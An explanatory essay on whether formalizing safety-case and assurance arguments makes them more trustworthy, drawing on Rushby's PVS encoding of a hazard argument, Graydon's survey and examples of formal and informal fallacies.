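# Does Formalizing Assurance Arguments Make Them More Trustworthy?

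## Assurance arguments and what it means to formalize them

An assurance case documents a claim about a system, the evidence for that claim, and the argument that links the two. This assurance argument runs from the evidence, through intermediate claims, to the top claim. A case whose claim is about safety is called a safety case. Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, trace the practice to the United Kingdom between the 1950s and the 1980s, where it followed several incidents, including a fire at a nuclear reactor. The medical and automotive industries now also use such cases.

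Most authors write that argument in ordinary sentences. Some computer scientists would rather formalize part or all of it, which means writing it in a language with exact rules so that software can check it. In the 2015 survey *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon found this idea in a 1992 description of an early argument editor, and doubted that formalization was worth the cost. The dispute is over whether formalizing an assurance argument makes it more trustworthy, meaning that when the argument is accepted, its conclusion is more likely to be true.

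The answer matters most to the person who must accept or reject a case, such as a regulator deciding whether a reactor may start up. A case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages (Rushby, 2013, *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*). If a program reports that the argument has no logical gap, the regulator may rely too heavily on that report and approve an unsafe reactor, or ignore it and spend scarce hours reviewing steps that a machine could have checked.

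### Claims, evidence and the step between them

Graydon gives the example of a woman who claims that there is no car in her garage. Her evidence is that she opened it, looked inside and saw no car. Her argument is the step from seeing no car to there being no car. Graydon would accept the conclusion only as far as her search was adequate, so a glance would be enough for a one-car garage but not for an unlit warehouse.

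Most such arguments are drawn in one of two diagram notations. The first, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by a British association called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is its current definition. In GSN, the woman's claim goes in a rectangle, called a goal, at the top of the page. Below it, a parallelogram, called a strategy, describes the reasoning, here "argument from a search of the whole garage". Two more goals hang from the strategy, reading "she looked at the whole floor" and "she would notice any car standing there". A circle under the first, called a solution, refers to the evidence, here her signed statement. The second has no evidence yet, so a hollow diamond beneath it marks it as undeveloped. An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, perhaps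 "nobody has driven a car in since". Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it.

The second notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, whose *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". The garage case in CAE would have a claim at the top, an argument node below it and the signed statement as evidence at the bottom. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that the notations differ mainly in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows, which in CAE point from the support to the claim. The larger difference is that CAE authors may write at length in the argument node about why the evidence is enough, while GSN authors rely more on the shape of the diagram.

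Assumptions and context are easy to overlook in either notation, even though a conclusion can depend mostly on them. Heavner and Holloway imagine a writer who knows that half the people on the planet are male and concludes that at least four in five students in a certain room are male. The conclusion looks far too strong until the writer adds that the room is in a boys' school.

A tidy diagram in any notation does not guarantee that the argument is true. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument", and offers GSN as a way to set out reasoning so that others can understand and challenge it.

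### Two jobs, many readers

An assurance case serves two purposes, which Rushby calls reasoning and communication. For reasoning, the argument should approach the standard of a mathematical proof, even though the evidence it rests on is open to doubt. For communication, it should help people understand, explore and challenge the case.

Those people change over the life of a system. Designers use the argument while developing the system, and assessors and certifiers use it to judge whether the result is safe enough. Operators need it before they change a procedure, and maintainers consult it before they alter anything. Safety engineers compare it with how the system performs in the field. Graydon adds a list of what they all need to find in the document, including what "adequately safe" means for this system and how the designers assumed people would use it. For instance, an operator who wants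 to run a plant with a smaller night crew has to be able to find out whether the safety argument assumes the larger one.

The two jobs can conflict. Heavner and Holloway point out that even a GSN diagram can put off readers who must learn what each shape means before they can follow the argument, and they propose prose and tables as alternatives. Symbolic logic requires even more training. Graydon notes that software engineers study it at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not have.

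### Three senses of "formal"

People who disagree about formal arguments may not have the same thing in mind. Graydon separates three properties that the word covers.

One is fixed syntax, that is, rules for which elements an author may connect to which. SCSC lets a goal rest on other goals, on a strategy or on a solution, and it forbids loops, so that no goal may support itself even indirectly. SCSC writes these rules in prose, but they can also be written mathematically. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, whose work Graydon surveys, define a partial argument as a tuple ⟨N, l, t, →⟩, where N is the set of nodes, l gives the type of each node, t gives its contents and → records the connections. Software can use such a definition to reject a diagram with a forbidden connection. But a node can still contain any sentence, so a program that finds loops of arrows will miss two nodes that make the same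 claim in different words.

Another is the use of symbols in place of sentences. Graydon's example concerns thrust reversers, the devices that turn an aircraft engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. In English the claim is that the reversers cannot operate while the aircraft is in the air. In symbols it is

¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en

which reads "if not on the ground, then thrust reversers not enabled". Somebody must first explain in English what the two symbols stand for. The formula is also only a claim. An engineer might support it with a proof about the control software or with a few hundred test landings.

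The remaining sense concerns the kind of inference. In a deductive argument, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence may still overturn it. Most safety arguments, Graydon observes, contain an inductive step of roughly this form:

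- The engineers carried out hazard identification adequately.
- They have acceptably managed every hazard they identified.
- Therefore they have acceptably managed every hazard.

An accident from a hazard that nobody thought of would refute the conclusion without contradicting either premise. An author can make the step deductive by changing the first premise to "the engineers have identified all hazards". The conclusion then follows with certainty, but the author has to defend a much stronger premise with inductive support. In Graydon's words, the change would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". GSN authors can put that induction in an assumption, a standard element for statements they deliberately leave without support. One of SCSC's sample diagrams has a strategy of arguing from the elimination of all hazards, with an attached assumption that all credible hazards have been identified.

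An argument can be formal in any one of these senses and informal in the other two, as the first three rows below show. The transplant example comes from Tolchinsky and colleagues, whose work is also in Graydon's survey. They built a tool for decisions such as whether to transplant a given organ into a given patient. The tool uses a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion.

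| Argument | Fixed syntax | Symbols | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The garage argument drawn in GSN | Yes | No | No |
| The garage argument in an engineer's private shorthand, with arrows that nobody has defined | No | Yes | No |
| The Socrates argument in plain English | No | No | Yes |
| Transplant decisions in a non-monotonic logic | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Socrates argument in a proof checker's language | Yes | Yes | Yes |

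A proof checker is software that confirms that a conclusion follows from stated premises by stated rules of logic. It needs all three properties, but many proposals call for fewer. Of the twenty papers in Graydon's survey, four would formalize the syntax of diagrams whose boxes still hold ordinary sentences, and eleven would turn some or all of the content into symbolic, deductive logic. Evidence for one kind of proposal does not carry over to the other. For example, evidence that fixed syntax saves drafting time would not show whether proof checking finds dangerous mistakes.

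### Valid and sound

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Rushby borrows a stock example from philosophy: Tweety is a bird, birds can fly, therefore Tweety can fly. If "birds" means "all birds", the argument is valid. But Tweety turns out to be a penguin, so the premise that all birds can fly is false and the argument, though valid, was never sound.

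Validity depends on form alone. Anyone who knows that A implies B, and knows A, can conclude B without knowing what A and B mean. Rushby considers this separation of reasoning from subject matter the hallmark of logic, and it also lets a computer check validity. Inductive arguments have no equivalent test, and Rushby, a longtime advocate of mechanized checking, concedes that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing them.

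The literature uses "sound" and "valid" loosely. When Rushby asks for arguments that are "deductively sound", he means valid in the sense given here, since he allows that the premises may be doubtful. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", where "valid" has its everyday meaning of well founded.

### Machine-readable and machine-checkable

An argument is machine-readable if it is stored in a structured form that programs can parse, search and update. It is machine-checkable, in the sense relevant to the dispute, if a program can also test whether its conclusions follow from its premises.

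The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) illustrates the gap. It is a data format from the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards for the computer industry, and it lets a supplier send a case to a customer or regulator who uses a different tool. Under OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), version 2.0 of the format, a tool conforms if it can import and export files with the prescribed structure. The file for the garage case would hold each claim as a separate record with a status label such as "assumed", "needsSupport" or "defeated", so a reviewer could use a program to list every claim that still lacks support.

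The link between two claims is also a record, of a type called AssertedInference. It means that the author believes one claim follows from the other, and OMG stresses that this belief is only an assertion. A file could conform to SACM even if it used "the garage door is green" to support "there is no car in the garage". OMG states that representing an argument in SACM does not imply that it is complete, valid or correct, and leaves evaluation outside the format's scope.

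Later versions have not changed this division of labour. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal release, along with a beta of version 2.4 from September 2026. A working draft for 2.4 adds ways to mark the logic as inductive, deductive or something else, and to store several conflicting assessments of the same case. Conformance still means importing and exporting files. A program can read from a "deductive" label what kind of step the author intended, but testing the step would take a different tool.

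### The two positions

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wants the reasoning in an assurance case to be deductive and checked by software. This would remove most doubt about the logic, and reviewers could focus on whether the premises are true and complete. Rushby accepts that judging the premises will always require people.

Graydon replies that the faults known to occur in real safety arguments concern what the words mean and whether the evidence is good enough, and a proof checker cannot find such faults. None of the twenty papers in the survey offered substantial evidence that formalization helps, or even that it addresses a common problem. Formalization could also make systems less safe if symbols keep some readers from understanding the argument and their misunderstandings cause more safety errors than the checker finds.

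Rushby and Graydon both treat this as an empirical question. Rushby wrote in 2010 that the value of checking depends on whether faulty logic is a significant hazard in real safety cases, and he called for experiments to test whether formalization helps. Graydon was still calling for such experiments in 2015.

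## What a proof checker can establish about a safety argument

*Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) makes the fullest case for checking safety arguments by machine, and bases it on a small worked example. Rushby translated a one-page argument about a control system into logical formulas and used software to prove that the conclusion follows from them.

The argument comes from *Safety Case Notations*, in which Michael Holloway of NASA compared five ways of writing a safety case as text. The argument concludes that the control system is acceptably safe because the engineers have dealt with three hazards, labelled only H1, H2 and H3. The evidence that they eliminated H1 is a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof about the design. H2 would be catastrophic, but its probability is below the limit for catastrophic hazards, one in a million per year, according to a fault tree analysis,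 which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. H3 is less severe, and its fault tree puts its probability below its limit of one in a thousand per year. The argument also cites process records showing that the developers built the software to the required integrity levels, which specify how strict the development process must be. The primary protection system required level 4 and the secondary one level 2.

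Rushby wrote this argument in the language of PVS, a verification system from SRI. *A Tutorial Introduction to PVS* (Crow, Owre and colleagues, 1995) explains how PVS works. The user writes axioms, which PVS accepts as true, and a theorem, which PVS tries to derive from them. Symbols can be uninterpreted, which means that only the axioms constrain them. In Rushby's example, the symbol `system` could stand for a reactor or a lift, and the proof would be the same.

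### The argument line by line

Rushby begins with whether the case makes the right claim in the first place:

```
good_doc(approp_claim_doc) IMPLIES appropriate(claim, system, context)
```

The right-hand side means that this is a suitable safety claim for this system in this setting. Whether it is suitable depends on law, precedent and experience, which somebody has to set out in a document, here `approp_claim_doc`. The whole formula means that if the document is good, the claim is appropriate. Reviewers who accept the document add `good_doc(approp_claim_doc)` as a further axiom, and PVS then derives that the claim is appropriate. Rushby concedes that the deduction is trivial. It is useful as a record of which document supports which statement, and of the reviewers' judgement that the document is adequate. Separate versions of `good_doc` could distinguish the developers' approval from the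 regulator's.

The hazards come next:

```
good_doc(hazard_doc) IMPLIES
  allhazards(claim, system, context) = {: H1, H2, H3 :}
```

The function `allhazards` stands for the set of all hazards relevant to the claim. If the hazard analysis is good, that set is exactly H1, H2 and H3. Rushby considered starting from all potential hazards and using a test, `ishazard`, to pick out the real ones. The two versions are almost logically equivalent, but the second implies that an objective list of potential hazards exists, which Rushby denies. With `allhazards`, people decide entirely by judgement which hazards are relevant, and the formula shows where that judgement enters.

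A third axiom carries the main reasoning:

```
appropriate(claim, system, context)
AND (FORALL h IN allhazards(claim, system, context): handles(system, h))
IMPLIES safe(claim, system, context)
```

In words, if the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard in the set, then the system is safe. A system can handle a hazard by eliminating it, as with H1, or by mitigating it. Mitigation requires two conditions:

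- `fta(s, h) <= max_prob(severity(h))`. The probability from the fault tree is no higher than the limit for a hazard of that severity.
- `integrity(s, h) >= sil(severity(h))`. The integrity level of the software is at least the level that the severity calls for.

More axioms supply the values for H2. If the hazard analysis is good, H2 is catastrophic. A catastrophic hazard may have a probability of at most 1/1,000,000 per year, and its software must reach level 5. The evidence that H2 meets the first requirement enters in the same way as before:

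```
good_doc(H2_fta_doc) IMPLIES fta(system, H2) <= 1/1000000
```

A matching axiom for `H2_integrity_doc` gives the software an integrity level of 5.

### From sign-offs to a conclusion

Suppose that the reviewers have accepted every document. PVS can then reason about H2 as follows:

1. The hazard analysis is good, so H2 is catastrophic. Its probability must be at most one in a million per year, and its software must reach level 5.
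2. The fault tree document is good, so the probability is at most one in a million.
3. The integrity document is good, so the software is at level 5.
4. Both conditions hold, so the system mitigates H2 and therefore handles it.

The proof for H3 follows the same steps with its own numbers, and the proof for H1 uses a rule for eliminated hazards. The set contains no other hazards, so the system handles every hazard in it. Since the claim is also appropriate, PVS derives `safe(claim, system, context)`.

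Rushby reports that the example can go into PVS almost verbatim and that checking it takes seconds. For a fuller version, PVS also listed the axioms used in the proof: the general rules for enumerating, eliminating and mitigating hazards, the limits attached to each severity, and the sign-offs. The sign-offs covered the appropriateness of the claim, the list of hazards and their severities, the verification of H1, the fault trees for H2 and H3, and the integrity of the software. The list of axioms may be the most useful output, because it contains everything a reviewer has to believe to accept the conclusion.

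Some of those beliefs are stronger than they look. Rushby's axiom treats a good fault tree as a guarantee of low probability, when it only makes a low probability likely. Holloway laid out the same argument in the style of a geometry proof but used the heading "Establish" instead of "Prove", because safety arguments are rarely, if ever, deductive. Rushby's version moves that uncertainty into the premises, and Graydon notes that Rushby leaves it unclear whether every such premise needs its own structured argument in ordinary language.

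### Breaking the case

Suppose an engineer finds a mistake in the fault tree for H2 and the reviewers withdraw their approval. Somebody deletes the axiom `good_doc(H2_fta_doc)` and reruns the proof. The formula linking a good document to a low probability is still there, but nothing now satisfies its condition.

To prove the theorem, PVS has to show that the claim is appropriate and that the system handles each of the three hazards. A proof can split into branches in this way, and Crow and colleagues explain that PVS counts the theorem as proved only when every branch is finished. The branches for H1 and H3 finish as before. The branch for H2 splits again into the two conditions for mitigation. The condition on integrity holds, while the other comes down to

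```
fta(system, H2) <= 1/1000000
```

and there the proof stops. Since `fta` is uninterpreted, the probability could be one in two for all that the remaining axioms imply. PVS has not shown that the system is unsafe. It has failed to show that the system is safe, and the unfinished branch identifies the support that is missing.

The same axioms determine the effect of other changes, each made separately to the original case:

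| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| H2's fault tree supports a limit of only one in 100,000 | The proof stops at H2, on probability |
| H2's software reaches only level 4 | The proof stops at H2, on integrity |
| The hazard analysis adds H4, but nobody extends the argument | The proof stops at H4 |
| The reviewers withdraw approval of the hazard analysis | The proof stops because there is no list of hazards |
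| The hazard analysis overlooks a real fourth hazard | The proof succeeds |
| The reviewers approve a fault tree that is wrong | The proof succeeds |

A missing sign-off is weak evidence for theorem proving, since a much simpler program could search a machine-readable case for claims without support. The mismatched numbers and the unhandled H4 are stronger evidence, because a list of approved documents would not reveal them and a tool has to compare statements from different parts of the argument to find them.

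A careful reader would probably find all of these errors too in an argument that fits on a single page, but Rushby worries about larger ones. In a thought experiment, Rushby slightly changes a sound safety case for a real system so that its conclusion no longer follows, then asks how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice. Rushby had repeatedly seen theorem provers find flaws in arguments that had seemed conclusive or obvious. An experienced practitioner had also told Rushby that regulators without a strong safety culture might accept almost any case after probing a few minor details.

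In the 2015 report, Rushby adds an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Many university students accept the argument that some roses fade quickly because all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly. The argument is invalid, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips, and a theorem prover would reject it immediately. But students judging a syllogism are weak evidence of how engineers review a plant they know, and none of these observations measures how often such engineers would miss an invalid step.

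### Contradictions and bad translations

A successful proof can mislead if the premises contradict each other, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose one team records the integrity level for H2 as 5, another records it as 4, and both statements end up in the case. PVS could then derive that 5 equals 4, and from that prove that the system is safe, whatever the fault trees show. Rushby therefore wants software to check for contradictions as well as gaps. One way to rule out contradictions is to give an interpretation of the symbols that makes all the premises true at once.

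Translation is a harder problem because a proof cannot confirm that the formulas match the argument the engineers had in mind. Holloway's text requires level 4 for the primary protection system, but Rushby's 2010 version requires level 5 for H2. PVS accepts this because the evidence axiom also uses level 5. Rushby's 2013 version restores level 4, but its printed rule for handling H2 depends only on H2's severity and integrity level, not on the probability from the fault tree. Both versions still prove the theorem that the system is safe. The differences do no harm here because the argument is only an illustration.

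In the summer-school lectures *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) identifies incorrect formalization as the dominant source of errors in formal verification. The lectures suggest that, after careful checking, an assessor might put the chance of a fault in the formal statements at around one in 10,000, and the chance that the prover wrongly accepted a theorem at one in 100,000 or less. Both figures are subjective, and Rushby says that the field still needs a basis for such estimates. A reviewer can at least concentrate on the axioms that PVS lists as used, because a mistake in any other axiom does not affect the proof.

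Writing the formulas can also expose a weakness in the original argument. When Rushby began the 2013 encoding, Holloway's paragraph on integrity levels turned out to be poorly connected to the rest of the argument. Rushby guessed that the missing link was an assumption in the fault tree for H2 that the software fails less often than some threshold, which development to level 4 is supposed to ensure. A regulator would want to see that assumption written down. But Rushby found the gap before there was anything for the prover to check, so a careful rewrite in structured English might have exposed it too.

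### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a safety case. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from what we know about the system. Epistemic doubt is about whether that knowledge is accurate and complete. In the example, whether a bound of one in 100,000 satisfies a limit of one in a million is a question of logic, while whether the analysts left a faulty valve out of the fault tree is an epistemic question.

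Rushby wants calculation to settle logic doubt. He was inspired by Leibniz, who hoped that philosophers in a dispute would one day say "let us calculate". The main challenge would then be epistemic doubt, which Rushby later worked on with Robin Bloomfield.

Rushby once used PVS to verify a version of the ontological argument for the existence of God. The proof is formally correct, but that will persuade few sceptics that God exists. Most will closely examine the premises and what the conclusion means in the formal language. Rushby wants reviewers of a safety case to do the same.

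Many premises in a safety case rest on expert judgement. Rushby proposes handling these with a proof rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. If used freely, this rule could hide most of a safety case behind a few formulas. Rushby therefore recommends breaking long justifications into smaller ones joined by explicit logic, and choosing premises that are easy to confirm. For example, a simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but the safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance. An expert can vouch for that figure more easily than for all the equations behind the simulation. Rushby expects claims of completeness, such as that the engineers have found every hazard, to be much harder to justify than claims of accuracy.

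The main benefit claimed for this division of labour is that it saves experts' time, since they could judge each premise, as Rushby puts it, in isolation. Graydon objects that people often cannot tell whether a premise is acceptable until they see how the argument uses it. If so, reviewers would still have to read the formal part of the case, and the saving would be smaller.

### Questioning a case with the prover

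The second benefit is that reviewers could change a premise and see what happens to the conclusion. Rushby demonstrates this on Holloway's example by giving each premise a switch, called a defeater, that a reviewer can turn on to disable the premise.

In the demonstration, reviewers first worry that H2 and H3 might occur together. The developers add a joint hazard, H23, and a rule that a system which handles H2 and H3 separately also handles H23, and the proof succeeds. The reviewers doubt the rule, because two protection systems that are each reliable might still fail at the same time. They activate the rule's defeater, and the proof fails. The developers then add evidence that the combined system worked in an earlier, similar setting, and the proof succeeds again. The reviewers are not sure that the setting was similar enough, and when they disable this premise too, the proof fails again.

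Finally, the developers argue that each line of support has weaknesses, but the two are independent and together they are enough. The reviewers agree and add an axiom that the two defeaters are not both true. PVS can now complete the proof, because at least one of the two rules holds and either one is enough to handle H23.

The exchange reflects well on the method, since every objection has an immediate and visible effect. But the last axiom decides the outcome, and it makes a large judgement. The reviewers had reservations about both rules, yet they declared it certain that at least one of them is right. PVS can derive what follows from that axiom but cannot check whether it is true.

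The third benefit is reuse. An author can replace the constants `claim`, `system` and `context` in the axiom about enumerating hazards with variables to get a general pattern that applies to any system. Rushby suggests that safety engineers could review such patterns as a community, so that each new case would depend less on the isolated judgement of the team that wrote it. Researchers at Adelard had identified eight such patterns by 2010. Rushby's example formalizes one of them, and he did not know whether the other seven would be as easy to formalize.

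Rushby also expected the computation to be manageable. The logic in the example is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every question written in it. But safety arguments are "large, but simple", and in 2010 solvers could already handle problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in seconds. Rushby thought engineers were unlikely to adopt the method unless it worked at the push of a button.

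### Classical logic or Toulmin's model

Some advocates of safety cases start from a different account of argument. In *The Uses of Argument*, published in 1958, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin objected that formal logic privileges certainty, while people in daily life argue for conclusions that are only probable. Rushby repeats one of Toulmin's examples: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin's model divides such an argument into six parts:

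- The claim is that Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.
- The grounds are that Peterson is a Swede.
- The warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics.
- The qualifier is "almost certainly".
- The backing supports the warrant, and might be figures on church membership.
- The rebuttal is a circumstance that would undermine the conclusion, such as Peterson having grown up in a Polish Catholic family.

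The developers of GSN and CAE acknowledge Toulmin's influence, but safety engineers seem to have dropped his qualifier. Rushby would like to restore it in any assurance case that is not fully deductive, so that each step shows whether the premises imply the conclusion or only suggest it.

For the finished case, however, Rushby prefers classical logic. Toulmin's approach suits ethics or aesthetics, where reasonable people may never agree on the premises. A safety case concerns a designed object and should rest on agreed evidence, so if the argument is sound, reasonable people have to accept the conclusion. Rushby wants them to resolve and record any disagreement about the evidence before running the proof. Rushby adds that Toulmin had only the printed page, on which an author must anticipate every objection, whereas a reader with a theorem prover can raise an objection and see its effect at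 once.

The two approaches are closer than this suggests. Rushby accepts that a `good_doc` axiom can link to something like Toulmin's warrant, a justification outside the logic. Experimental evidence does not favour Toulmin's approach. Adelman and colleagues asked people to use Toulmin's model to judge the soundness of arguments in two invented magazine articles, and the results were inconclusive. Rushby, who reports the study, notes that its task had little in common with reviewing a safety case.

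### Speculation and experiment

The example shows that a checker can verify the logic of a small safety argument. In 2010, Rushby requested experiments to find out whether this would improve real safety cases. In the 2013 paper on the two kinds of doubt, he still calls the proposals speculative and "perhaps, provocative", and advises researchers to "try this out and see if it works".

Holloway warned that a fair comparison of notations would be very difficult to design. An experimenter would have to decide who the readers are, whether they prefer words or pictures, and whether ease of writing matters more than ease of checking. The experimenter would also have to decide whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of a true claim or to convince them of a false one.

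## Errors that checking an argument's form cannot find

Part of the case against proof checking needs no experiment, because it follows from how a proof checker works. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument that Graydon makes runs as follows:

1. A proof checker works on the form of an argument and has no access to what the words mean.
2. It can therefore find an error only if the error shows in the form.
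3. The errors that reviewers have found in real safety arguments do not show in the form.
4. Nobody knows how often human reviewers miss errors that do.
5. Writing an argument in symbols takes effort and shuts out some readers.
6. So nobody has yet shown that proof checking makes safety arguments more trustworthy, or that any gain is worth the cost.

Rushby agrees that a checker cannot assess meaning, and writes in the 2015 report that automation "cannot detect errors in the subject matter of our arguments". The two disagree about how much useful work a checker can still do.

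### Formal and informal fallacies

A formal fallacy is an error that stays visible after someone replaces every term in the argument with a meaningless symbol. Graydon takes a list of eight from Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*. An imaginary industrial plant can supply an example of each:

| Formal fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Begging the question | The valve is safe, therefore the valve is safe. |
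| Incompatible premises | The alarm has never failed, and it failed in March, therefore the plant is safe. |
| Contradiction between premise and conclusion | Every valve can stick, therefore this valve cannot stick. |
| Denying the antecedent | If the pump fails, the alarm sounds. The pump has not failed, therefore the alarm will not sound. |
| Affirming the consequent | If the pump fails, the alarm sounds. The alarm is sounding, therefore the pump has failed. |
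| False conversion | All certified valves are steel, therefore all steel valves are certified. |
| Undistributed middle term | All certified valves are steel, and all our valves are steel, therefore all our valves are certified. |
| Illicit distribution of an end term | All reactors need a safety case, and no boiler is a reactor, therefore no boiler needs a safety case. |

A statement "distributes" a term if it covers everything the term refers to. Neither premise about steel valves covers all steel things, so the certified valves and "our" valves may be entirely different valves. The university students in Kahneman's example made the same mistake about roses and flowers that fade quickly. In the boiler example, the conclusion excludes boilers from the whole group of things that need a safety case, but the premise covers only the reactors in that group.

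A simple test of validity misses two of these errors. The circular argument "The valve is safe, therefore the valve is safe" is valid, since its conclusion cannot be false if its premise is true. An argument with incompatible premises is also valid, because a contradiction implies every statement. Software can find both errors, but only with extra tests.

To spot an informal fallacy, a reader must know what the words mean and how the world is. One such fallacy is equivocation, which Aristotle described in about 350 BCE and which consists of using the same word with different meanings in different parts of an argument. Another is arguing from ignorance, or concluding that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false. The argument about the empty garage has much the same form, and only someone who knows how well the woman searched can tell whether it is acceptable. *Formalism and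 Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument*, a chapter on informal logic, makes the general point that understanding natural arguments takes knowledge of the subject that the rules of a formal system do not capture.

### The Desert Bank

Graydon demonstrates equivocation with three lines of Prolog, a programming language in which the user states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. The first two lines state that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers. The third is a rule:

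```
adjacent(X, Y) :- is_a(X, Z), adjacent(Z, Y).
```

In English, anything that is a Z is adjacent to whatever Zs are adjacent to. Suppose a user asks Prolog whether the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river:

1. Prolog applies the rule, with the Desert Bank as X and the river as Y. It now needs a Z such that the Desert Bank is a Z and Zs are adjacent to rivers.
2. The fact that the Desert Bank is a bank supplies "bank" as a candidate for Z.
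3. The fact that banks are adjacent to rivers confirms the candidate, and Prolog answers yes.

The Desert Bank is a financial institution, whereas the banks beside rivers are strips of land. Each premise is acceptable under some meaning of "bank", but the conclusion is false.

If an author had written `money_bank` in one fact and `river_bank` in the other, the proof would have failed because Prolog would have found no match for Z. Some formal languages also give each symbol a type and reject text that puts one type where another belongs. Matsuno and Taguchi, whose work Graydon surveys, describe a template with a blank for the name of a system. A type checker would catch a careless author filling that blank with "Railway hazards". Both safeguards work only if someone has already separated the two meanings.

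The example proves that a formally correct argument can equivocate. It is not evidence that this happens often or that reviewers would miss it, because Graydon chose a case obvious to any human reader.

### Symbols get their meaning from sentences

Equivocation is harder to notice when two teams define the same symbol differently. In the formula about thrust reversers, `¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en`, suppose the safety team uses `on_grnd` to mean that the aircraft is on the ground, while the software team uses it to mean that a sensor in the landing gear reports weight. The software team proves that the formula holds for the control software. If the sensor sticks and keeps reporting weight in flight, the software may enable the reversers in the air. The software team's proof is still correct, but it does not support the safety team's claim that the reversers are disabled whenever the aircraft is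 in the air.

Both definitions are ordinary sentences outside the proof. Graydon points out that such sentences can be ambiguous even when the symbols are not, and that a well-chosen name can mislead a reader. If someone renamed `safe` to `q` throughout the control-system example, PVS would complete the same proof, but readers would not find the new name reassuring.

Advocates of formalization accept this limit. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Cliff Jones, a pioneer of formal methods, who wrote that mathematics can at most show that a program satisfies its formal specification. Whether the specification does anything useful, he wrote, is "an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

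### A machine-checked proof of God's existence

A theorem can be very different from the claim that people read into it, as Rushby's own proof of God's existence shows. *The Ontological Argument in PVS* (Rushby, 2013) encodes an argument that St Anselm of Canterbury devised in 1078. Anselm starts from the idea of something than which nothing greater can be conceived. If it existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which also exists in reality. So it must exist in reality.

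The PVS version has a collection of beings and a relation called "greater than". For any two different beings, at least one is greater than the other. Three axioms follow:

- There is a being than which none is greater.
- Some being really exists.
- Any being that really exists is greater than any being that does not.

Two different beings cannot both be greatest, because one would be greater than the other, so there is exactly one greatest being. Suppose it does not really exist. Some other being does really exist, and by the last axiom that being is greater than the greatest, which is impossible. Therefore the greatest being really exists. The proof takes ten routine steps in PVS.

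Rushby then checked that the axioms do not contradict each other by finding an interpretation that makes them all true. In it, the beings are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, "greater than" means "less than", and "really exists" means "is less than 4". The greatest being is then 0, and the theorem means that 0 is less than 4. Interpreting the theorem as a claim about God therefore has to be defended in words.

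Rushby explains that engineers writing a safety case are in a better position than Anselm. Anselm wanted to compel belief in one reading, whereas engineers only need axioms that are true of their system and a theorem that expresses a property they care about. It does no harm if the same proof also describes something else. Rushby's one exception is that, although it is fairly easy to see that each proved property contributes to safety, it is hard to be sure that together they cover everything "safe" should mean.

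The same argument shows that begging the question is only partly a formal matter. An earlier version by Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta has the premise that if a being does not really exist, then there is a greater one. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, proposes a strict test for such premises. Let C be the conclusion, Q the suspect premise and P all the other premises. Then Q begs the question if

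P ⊢ C ≡ Q

that is, if anyone who accepts P can prove that C and Q are equivalent. PVS can derive the conclusion from Oppenheimer and Zalta's premise, and the premise from the conclusion, so their version fails the test.

The ordinary proof did not reveal the circularity, because a circular argument is valid. Software can reveal it if somebody thinks to run the reverse proof. Even then, Oppenheimer and Zalta reject the charge, and Rushby leaves readers to decide whether this kind of circularity should trouble them.

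### Evidence that is not good enough

A premise can be perfectly clear and still rest on weak evidence. Graydon imagines an engineer who enters

```
wcet(task_1, 250)
```

on the basis of unit tests, which run small pieces of a program separately. The formula gives the task's worst-case execution time, the longest it could ever take. Tests reveal only how long it took on the inputs that the engineer tried, and a rarer input might take longer. Another engineer might write a rule instead:

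code_reviewed ∧ unit_tests_passed ⇒ meets_deadlines

Slow code can pass both a review and its unit tests. A proof checker will use either premise as readily as a good one.

Rushby (2015) gives simpler examples of both mistakes, in arguments that a theorem prover accepts. "All men are blue-eyed, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is blue-eyed" contains a bad rule, like the one about deadlines. "All men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, therefore Spiderman is mortal" contains a bad fact, like the execution time.

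Bloomfield and Rushby advise authors to separate what they measured from the more useful claim they want to draw from it. Here the measurement is that no test took longer than 250 units of time, and the useful claim is that the task will never take longer than that. A reviewer can then see which step to question.

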